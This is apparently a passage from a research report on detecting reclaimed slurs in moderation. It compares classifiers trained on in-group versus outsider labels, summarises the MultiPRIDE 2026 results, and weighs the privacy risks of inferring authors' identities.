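Suvarna and colleagues tested whether members' labels also make better training data. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on about 6,150 posts from *ModelCitizens*, using a different set of labels for each copy. They tested each copy against members' labels on another 669 posts.

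| Labels used for training | Accuracy against members' labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Members' and outsiders' combined | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

The best model tested without such training, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 69.7%. Perspective scored 58.6%, slightly worse than the roughly 60% a program could get by calling every post harmless.

Most of the improvement came from training on labels for this kind of post, whoever supplied them. Outsiders' labels raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and using members' labels instead raised it by another 2.9, or about 19 of the 669 test posts. With a test of this size, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the extra gain could be partly luck. The classifier trained on members' labels got only two more posts right than the one trained on the combined labels.

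An accuracy of 75% may also be close to the best any classifier could achieve on these test labels, because each label came from just three members and another three might have answered differently. Outsiders' labels matched members' labels on 72.5% of the whole dataset, so the trained model agreed with members about as often as a panel of outsiders did.

The machine-written statements in *ModelCitizens* were not chosen for their slurs, so they provide little evidence about reclaimed uses. Two projects on reclaimed slurs used labels from mixed or expert annotators rather than from members alone.

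Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues (2024), in *ReCLAIM Project*, asked a version of the language model Qwen to find reclaimed uses of slurs in 1,742 Italian tweets, without training it on any examples. Three experts had labelled 168 of the tweets as reclaimed, but the researchers had not recruited them as members of the targeted group. The best of four prompts, which listed all the slurs in question, reached an accuracy of 82%, lower than the 90% that answering "not reclaimed" every time would have scored.

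Accuracy is misleading when one answer is so common, so Cuccarini and colleagues also reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed uses and for all other uses. The best prompt scored 0.58, compared with about 0.47 for always answering "not reclaimed". The model could find some reclaimed uses, but it made many mistakes.

Trained systems did much better in a 2026 competition, at least in Italian. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes how 19 teams tried to identify reclaimed uses of LGBTQ+ terms in 4,983 posts. Five people labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance members and outsiders. The majority decided the gold label.

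| Language | Reclaimed posts | Annotators' alpha | Best macro F1 from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The systems did best in Italian, the language where annotators agreed most. Disagreement makes gold labels less predictable, but Italian was also easier because a program could get many posts right by memorising words. One Italian slur has a variant with two letters swapped, and every use of it in the test set was reclaimed, but only 5 of the 456 uses of "trans" were.

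The winning English system used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small language model, with a database of reclaimed terms. Its macro F1 of 0.64 overstates how well it identified reclaimed uses, because most posts were not reclaimed and it usually recognised those. It labelled 67 posts as reclaimed, 22 of them correctly, and missed another 37. Its F1 for reclaimed uses was 0.35.

### When nobody knows who wrote the post

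A classifier that sees only the text must give a post the same label whether a member or an outsider wrote it. In Dorn and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of posts were harmful from an outsider but not from a member. If each post were equally likely to come from either, such a classifier would be wrong at least about a third of the time, however well it processed the text.

Platforms often do not know whether an author belongs to the targeted group, but the author's profile may contain clues. The organisers of MultiPRIDE therefore gave teams the authors' biographies for the Italian and Spanish posts. More than half of the systems tested with and without the biographies did worse with them, and no score rose by much more than 0.03. Two of the teams whose scores fell most thought the biographies had added noise, and one cited generic phrases such as "music lover".

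Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer membership more directly. They had a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the user seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second program to reproduce those guesses and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. In their own tests, the combined system had a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler classifier. The differences were not statistically significant. They acknowledge that profiling users raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and they used the guesses only to train their system.

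Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even if it would improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. A platform that can identify gay users to protect their jokes can also give a hostile government a list of them. Wrong guesses also do harm, because a member mistaken for an outsider would lose posts that other members are allowed to make. Even an identity that users state openly can count against them. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans".

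A platform could sometimes use the setting of a post instead of inferring whether its author belongs to the targeted group. If nine in ten people who post in a forum for gay men are gay, treating everyone who posts there as gay would misjudge about 7% of posts. This assumes that whether a post is derogatory depends on the author's identity for two-thirds of posts, as it did in Dorn and colleagues' data. This approach would not help with a public reply to a stranger, and hostile visitors to the forum could exploit the platform's leniency.

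Platforms can also let readers decide what to filter, without having to determine who the author is. Chance and colleagues mention a user study in which a participant objected to an on-off filter for the n-word because Black users who turned it on to avoid abuse would also stop seeing their friends' reclaimed uses.
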